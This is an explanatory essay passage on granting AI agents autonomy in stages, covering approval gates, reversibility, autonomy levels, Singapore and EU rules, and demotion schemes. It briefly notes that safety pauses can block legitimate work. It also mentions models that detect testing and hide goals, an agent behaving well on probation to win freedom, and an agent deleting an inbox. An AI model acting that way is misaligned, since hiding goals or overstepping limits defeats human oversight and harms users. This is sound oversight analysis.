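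A cautious rule can block legitimate work, and some evidence suggests how much. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that pauses an agent when the agent lacks required information, can't confirm the current state or has no clear approval for a major step. In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the software blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and scored between 75% and 92% for usability on authorized ones. If 10 in every 1,000 actions were hazardous, and the software blocked 90% of those and 15% of the rest, it would stop 9 hazardous actions and about 150 legitimate ones.

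Caution can also stop an agent from learning. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a version of their robot program that made several estimates of whether a reset would succeed and canceled an action if any estimate was too low. In the grid world, at high thresholds, this version never explored enough to solve the task. A version that canceled an action only if every estimate was too low explored efficiently. The choice between the two versions made little difference in their more realistic simulations, so the problem isn't inevitable.

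For a research agent, a rule that delays only new actions would also worsen the narrow exploration that Lange and colleagues criticize. If familiar experiments run at once and unfamiliar ones wait a day for approval, the agent will complete more of the familiar ones, and a system that selects for quick results will come to favor them. This harm would be hard to notice because no record would show the discoveries the agent missed.

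The group can avoid much of this by applying the rule to unfamiliar effects, not unfamiliar ideas. The effects of simulating a solvent that nobody has considered before still stay in the sandbox, and the database still has a backup when an edit is based on a bizarre theory. If 60% of the agent's calls contain new ideas but only 2% could have effects that the group doesn't know how to undo or limit, the reviewers are back to less than two hours of work a day. This requires the group to understand its tools well, including where a simulation can send data and who reads the database.

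The group still doesn't know how the untried synthesis will behave, but it can learn more by starting with a tenth of a milliliter and measuring the heat and gas given off. The result is an imperfect precedent for the full five milliliters, because a mixture with 50 times the volume has only about a quarter as much surface per milliliter through which to lose heat. A reaction that stayed cool in the small trial could still heat up uncontrollably in the larger one. The group would do better to increase the volume in several steps and treat each step as partly new.

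## Granting autonomy in stages

A common way to handle uncertain risks is to start with tight limits and loosen them only if the results so far are good. One example is scaling up a new mixture in steps, with a check before each increase. European law applies the same approach to genetically modified organisms.

### From the greenhouse to the field

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), still in force in amended form, governs the release of genetically modified organisms such as crops. Lawmakers explained in its preamble that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of a release may be irreversible. They therefore adopted a "step by step" principle. Developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe.

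Suppose a company has grown a new kind of maize in a greenhouse and wants to sell it:

1. The company applies to a national authority for a field trial and submits a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan.
2. The authority normally has 90 days to decide. The company can't plant anything outdoors until it has written consent.
3. After the trial, the company reports what it has learned about risks to people and the environment.
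4. To sell the maize, the company applies again. By then it must have done satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that the crop could affect.
5. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years, after which the company has to renew it.

Each permission is narrow, so the company must submit a separate notification if it wants to sell the maize for a new purpose. Authorities can use a lighter procedure once they have enough experience with particular organisms, but only in particular ecosystems. They can also change the conditions of a trial, suspend it or end it when they learn of a new risk.

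Ending a trial stops further planting, but it doesn't bring back pollen that has blown into a neighbor's field, so the power to end a trial is most useful while the trial is small. But a small trial may miss effects that take years or millions of plants to appear, so companies must keep monitoring after a product reaches the market. The European Commission has proposed changes to the directive, including new provisions for modified micro-organisms, according to Applied Microbiology International's *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*.

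### Five roles for the user

Developers of AI agents often describe stages of freedom as autonomy levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. Its five levels correspond to five roles for the user. The examples in the table apply these levels to the electrolyte group.

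| Level and role | What the user does | Example with minor consequences | Example with serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent suggests a title for a chart | The agent suggests a temperature for a dangerous reaction |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | They write a summary together | They edit the only copy of the data together |
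| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent asks which papers to read | The agent asks which outsiders should get the results |
| 4. Approver | Signs off on important actions and removes obstacles | The user approves the format of a report | The user approves an untried synthesis |
| 5. Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent runs simulations in a sandbox | The agent emails unpublished results |

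Every level has both kinds of example, so an agent's level isn't a measure of how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues similarly treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do and where it works. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision. They doubt that level 5 is worth the risk in most cases, but think it may be justified in a closed environment such as a sandbox. They also note that an agent that needs one click of approval to carry out a risky plan may be about as risky as one that needs none.

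Real use shows the same pattern. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score agents' tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while automated checks on whether computer systems were running properly averaged 1.1 and 8.0.

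Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Specifying the tools makes the certificate more informative than a level alone, because an agent that gains access to a database can do much more damage.

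Their proposed test for assigning a level is less helpful here. An evaluator gives the agent tasks without any help, then gradually adds help until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This measures competence, and an agent could pass with no help on tasks where mistakes do no harm.

### What governments ask for

Some official guidance now ties an agent's freedom to the consequences of its actions. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for companies. The framework divides risk into the impact of an error and its likelihood, and it lists reversibility among the factors that affect impact. A meeting is easy to reschedule, for example, but an email to an outsider or a signed contract is hard to take back. The framework puts autonomy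 and complexity under likelihood, because they make an agent less predictable and errors more common. This fits the expected-loss formula, which also separates the chance of an error from the loss it causes.

IMDA advises companies to require human approval for irreversible actions (such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments), high-stakes decisions and unusual behavior. If an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy, the software should refuse by default. Companies should also track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since very fast approvals may mean nobody is reading the requests.

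IMDA suggests starting the rollout with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It gave them only to its own staff, on less critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It then started extending them to other agencies and connecting them to a few approved tools. GovTech also found that constant requests for approval were tiring people out, so it let users run agents in sandboxes, which contained them well enough that some commands no longer needed approval.

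Another of IMDA's cases shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests into three groups by severity, reversibility and how practical it was for a person to review them:

- **About 60% of requests.** The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. They include password resets and requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible.
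- **About 30%.** The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- **About 10%.** The agent isn't allowed to touch these, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it might not do so for two weeks or more, and it can't undo whatever the wrong person read in that time. At least some access requests therefore belong in the group that needs an engineer's approval.

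Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has a similar oddity. According to IMDA, a user's approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval to run a command can last for the whole project. Yet file edits are often easier to undo than commands. Tencent partly makes up for this by having CodeBuddy ask again when a familiar command looks suspicious.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also came out of a meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Besides calibrating human decisions to reversibility, it proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would use performance data to decide when to relax them. It also calls for operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them, and makes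 whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for doing so.

This principle leaves open how much reliability is enough, and whether reliability at one task should count toward permission to do another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance has not kept up with how companies already grant autonomy.

The European Union's AI Act regulates whole uses of AI, such as recruitment, rather than single actions. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems, which carry extra duties. To do so, the Commission must find a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The criteria include whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse with the technical means available, how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it.

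Lawmakers added an exception under which harms to health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Even a bruise that heals in two weeks is therefore not easily reversible in law, which avoids the problem with definitions that compare only the states before and after. But these are the harms the Commission looks for when it applies the criteria, so reversibility can do little to keep a use off the list, at least when the harm is clear.

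The duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type. Even then, they won't cover many agents, because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but an agent that writes and deploys code doesn't automatically qualify, even though it might delete a production database.

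### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules may not cover every situation. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay. On long tasks, Claude can sometimes avoid the delay by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic also expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but considers it a much bigger step to give them power that nobody can take back.

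In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to limit side effects and make them easy to reverse where possible, for example by saving a copy of a document before making large edits.

This is sensible advice, but a company can't rely on a model to follow it. Liu and colleagues tested models from both developers and found no sign that the models were more cautious about changing things than about looking things up. IMDA recommends controls outside the model where possible, because a model may lose an instruction or someone may get it to ignore one. The agent that deleted a user's inbox had lost an instruction to ask first, but software that blocked deletions would still have worked.

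### How people hand over control

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives some idea of how much autonomy people grant in practice. Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made using Claude. They then had Claude classify each call in context:

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
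| A human appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and 0.8% are irreversible, a person spending five minutes on each of those eight could review them all in 40 minutes, so requiring approval for irreversible actions would be quite practical. The replay by Waghmare and Sufi was less encouraging, averaging more than one interruption per harmless run. The burden of review depends heavily on which calls need approval.

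The 0.8% is also uncertain because irreversible calls are rare, so Claude's labeling errors could change the estimate substantially. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6%. If it found them all but also mislabeled 0.5% of the reversible calls, the true share would be about 0.3%. Claude often couldn't know whether a backup existed or whether an action was only part of a test. It also judged one call at a time, so the study can't show how often a series of individually reversible calls was harder to undo as a whole.

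The 73% is an upper bound because, when the researchers checked, Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it identified no involvement. The published figures also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible calls. The 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement could in principle include all of the irreversible 0.8%.

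Anthropic also studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

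That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't compare accident rates, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

Anthropic, which sells the product, concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is being able to intervene. That standard works well for a programmer who can undo a bad edit. But interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has sent an email, so a person can intervene in an irreversible action only if the agent asks first.

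### How far a good record reaches

If an agent is to earn more autonomy, someone has to decide what its record is worth. Suppose a group accepts an expected loss of L per action. By the earlier rule, n error-free trials support an error rate of at most about 3/n, so the group can allow actions for which the average cost of an error is at most

Ln/3.

If L is $5.50, 60 error-free trials would justify actions whose errors cost $110 on average, and 600 would raise that to $1,100. The allowable average cost of an error rises in proportion to the number of error-free trials, provided that the new actions resemble the old ones.

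Success on reversible tasks often doesn't predict success on irreversible ones, and it can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a coding agent gets a program right on 70% of its attempts and can run tests and try again. If its attempts are independent, it will succeed within four tries 99.2% of the time. Its record of finished tasks will look excellent, but it gets only one try at sending an email. A group deciding whether to let the agent send email should therefore record how often it is right the first time.

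An agent's record can also depend on the people who were checking its work. If a chemist rejects one in ten of the agent's proposed edits and the rest turn out fine, the database may stay free of errors, but partly because of the chemist's checks. Once the chemist stops checking, the group should expect errors in about 10% of edits, so it needs to count every rejected proposal as an error when judging the agent.

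Different actions also require different skills. Thousands of correct database edits show that the agent can handle numbers and units, but not that it can recognize which results are confidential. And an agent might behave differently when the stakes change. Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can detect when they are being tested and may hide dangerous abilities or goals. A model with the goal of gaining more freedom would have good reason to behave well during probation, and no number of clean trials on minor tasks could rule this out.

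An agent's bad record on one kind of task probably predicts its behavior on another better than a good record does. If an agent is careless with edits that people can undo, nobody should let it send emails. But a good record with edits is only a reason to start testing its emails.

The simplest response is to require separate evidence for each class of action, much as European authorities require experience with a given organism in a given ecosystem. Collecting evidence about irreversible actions by letting the agent take them is risky, so the group can instead have the agent write emails that a person checks and sends. Every draft then counts as a trial, and a bad one does no harm.

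An agent that writes eight drafts a day would take about 38 days to write 300. If all were error-free, they would show an error rate of at most 1%, which by the formula justifies letting the agent send emails alone when an error would cost up to $550. If an error would cost $10,000, the agent would need roughly 5,500 error-free drafts, which would take almost two years. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. An agent may never earn permission to take an irreversible action alone if it rarely takes that action and an error would be expensive.

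### Taking permission back

Permission should also be reversible. Suppose a state lets a company run driverless cars on city streets and then on freeways. After a few months, several of the cars drive into a closed construction zone on a freeway. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the cars from freeways the same day and lets them keep running in the city.

If the company's cars drove most of their miles on city streets, their record is weak evidence about freeways, even if they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. At 65 miles an hour, a car has almost seven times as much kinetic energy as at 25. Stopping, which is often the safest response to confusion on a quiet street, can be dangerous on a freeway.

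The state can withdraw permission in a day, but doing so wouldn't undo a fatal crash. In this example it rightly acts on a warning sign instead of waiting for permanent harm. It also keeps the restriction narrow, because a mistake at a freeway construction zone is only weak evidence that the cars are unsafe on city streets.

A company can make this kind of demotion automatic for an AI agent. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1% on a reversible task and makes the agent ask for approval again if it makes four or more errors in 100 actions. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would lose its permission by bad luck about 2% of the time, while one with an error rate of 5% would lose it about 74% of the time. For irreversible actions, one serious near miss should be enough, such as a confidential attachment that a person catches while the email is still in the outbox.

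Automatic demotion is useful because people are reluctant to take away a tool they rely on. It works only if the company has staff who can take over the approvals and someone notices the agent's errors. An agent whose mistakes go undetected will keep its permissions and may be given more.

Updates are another reason to withdraw permission. A new version of a model may score better on average but make mistakes the old one didn't. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as a small adjustment to the instructions, but says a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. Feng and colleagues would similarly let developers renew a certificate faster after a minor update.

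An agent can change without an update, by accumulating memories and adapting while it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Such drift would also undermine any staged scheme, because if the group can't tell when the agent has changed, it can't tell which parts of the record still apply.

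### A scheme for the research agent

The electrolyte group could give its agent a separate path for each tool. The numbers below use the earlier figures, with an acceptable expected loss of $5.50 per action.

| Tool | At first | After good results | What ends the wider permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs freely in a sandbox, at up to $30 per run and $300 a month | Larger budget | An attempt to connect to anything outside the sandbox |
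| Shared database | Proposes edits for a chemist to make | Makes its own edits, with up to 100 awaiting review | An error that the regular check missed, or four errors in 100 edits |
| Email | Writes drafts for a person to send | Sends fixed-format messages to approved contacts | One serious near miss |
| Synthesis | Makes only familiar mixtures, with a chemist's approval each time | Makes familiar mixtures alone, and new ones in steps | Unexpected heat, gas or pressure |

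In simulation, the agent can start at level 5, with people only observing, because the sandbox and the spending caps limit the harm. The group doesn't need to approve its ideas, however strange, but someone still has to check a result before the group bases other work on it.

The agent can edit the shared database itself after 60 correct proposals in a row, but only if the group has shown that it can find and repair bad edits. To show this, the group plants 300 errors in a copy of the database and confirms that its comparison with the instruments' files, run every two weeks, finds them all and that the backups restore the right values. The group can tolerate a limited number of errors that it catches in time, because it expected some. An error that the comparison misses is more serious, because the group allowed the edits on the assumption that it would catch nearly all errors.

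**Email.** After 300 drafts without a serious error, the agent can send messages to arrange meetings or order supplies. The software lets it fill in only a date, a time or a catalog number, so the messages can't contain a trade secret, and it holds each one for an hour in case someone spots a mistake. A person still sends anything that contains unpublished results. If a leak could cost $1 million, the agent would need about 545,000 error-free drafts before it could send those messages itself, which would take 187 years at eight drafts a day.

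**Synthesis.** Once a chemist has approved 60 of the agent's requests in a row, it can make familiar mixtures without asking, as long as an error would cost no more than about $110 in reagents and cleaning. A new mixture starts at a tenth of a milliliter in the sealed cabinet. If the heat and gas stay within the expected range, a chemist can allow half a milliliter, then two, then five. Each approval covers only that mixture, at that temperature and volume. The product stays in the cabinet until someone has assessed its toxicity, because a good result for heat is no evidence that the product is safe to touch.

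Someone has to decide when the agent moves to the next stage. European law separates the company that wants to release an organism from the authority that gives consent, and the group could do something similar on a small scale. The researchers who want faster results could request a promotion and a safety officer from outside the project could decide whether to grant it, though demoting the agent shouldn't need anyone's approval.

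When the developer updates the model, the group has to measure the agent's error rate again, but it can keep its other evidence. The backups work as before, and a mixture gives off the same heat whichever model proposed it. At 20 proposed edits a day, the agent could regain its database permission in three days, but the 300 email drafts would again take about 38 days. If updates arrive every two months, the agent could send its own emails only about a third of the time. The group could shorten the wait by giving the new model the situations behind the old drafts, though it would also have to use some new ones, in case the old emails were in the model's training data.
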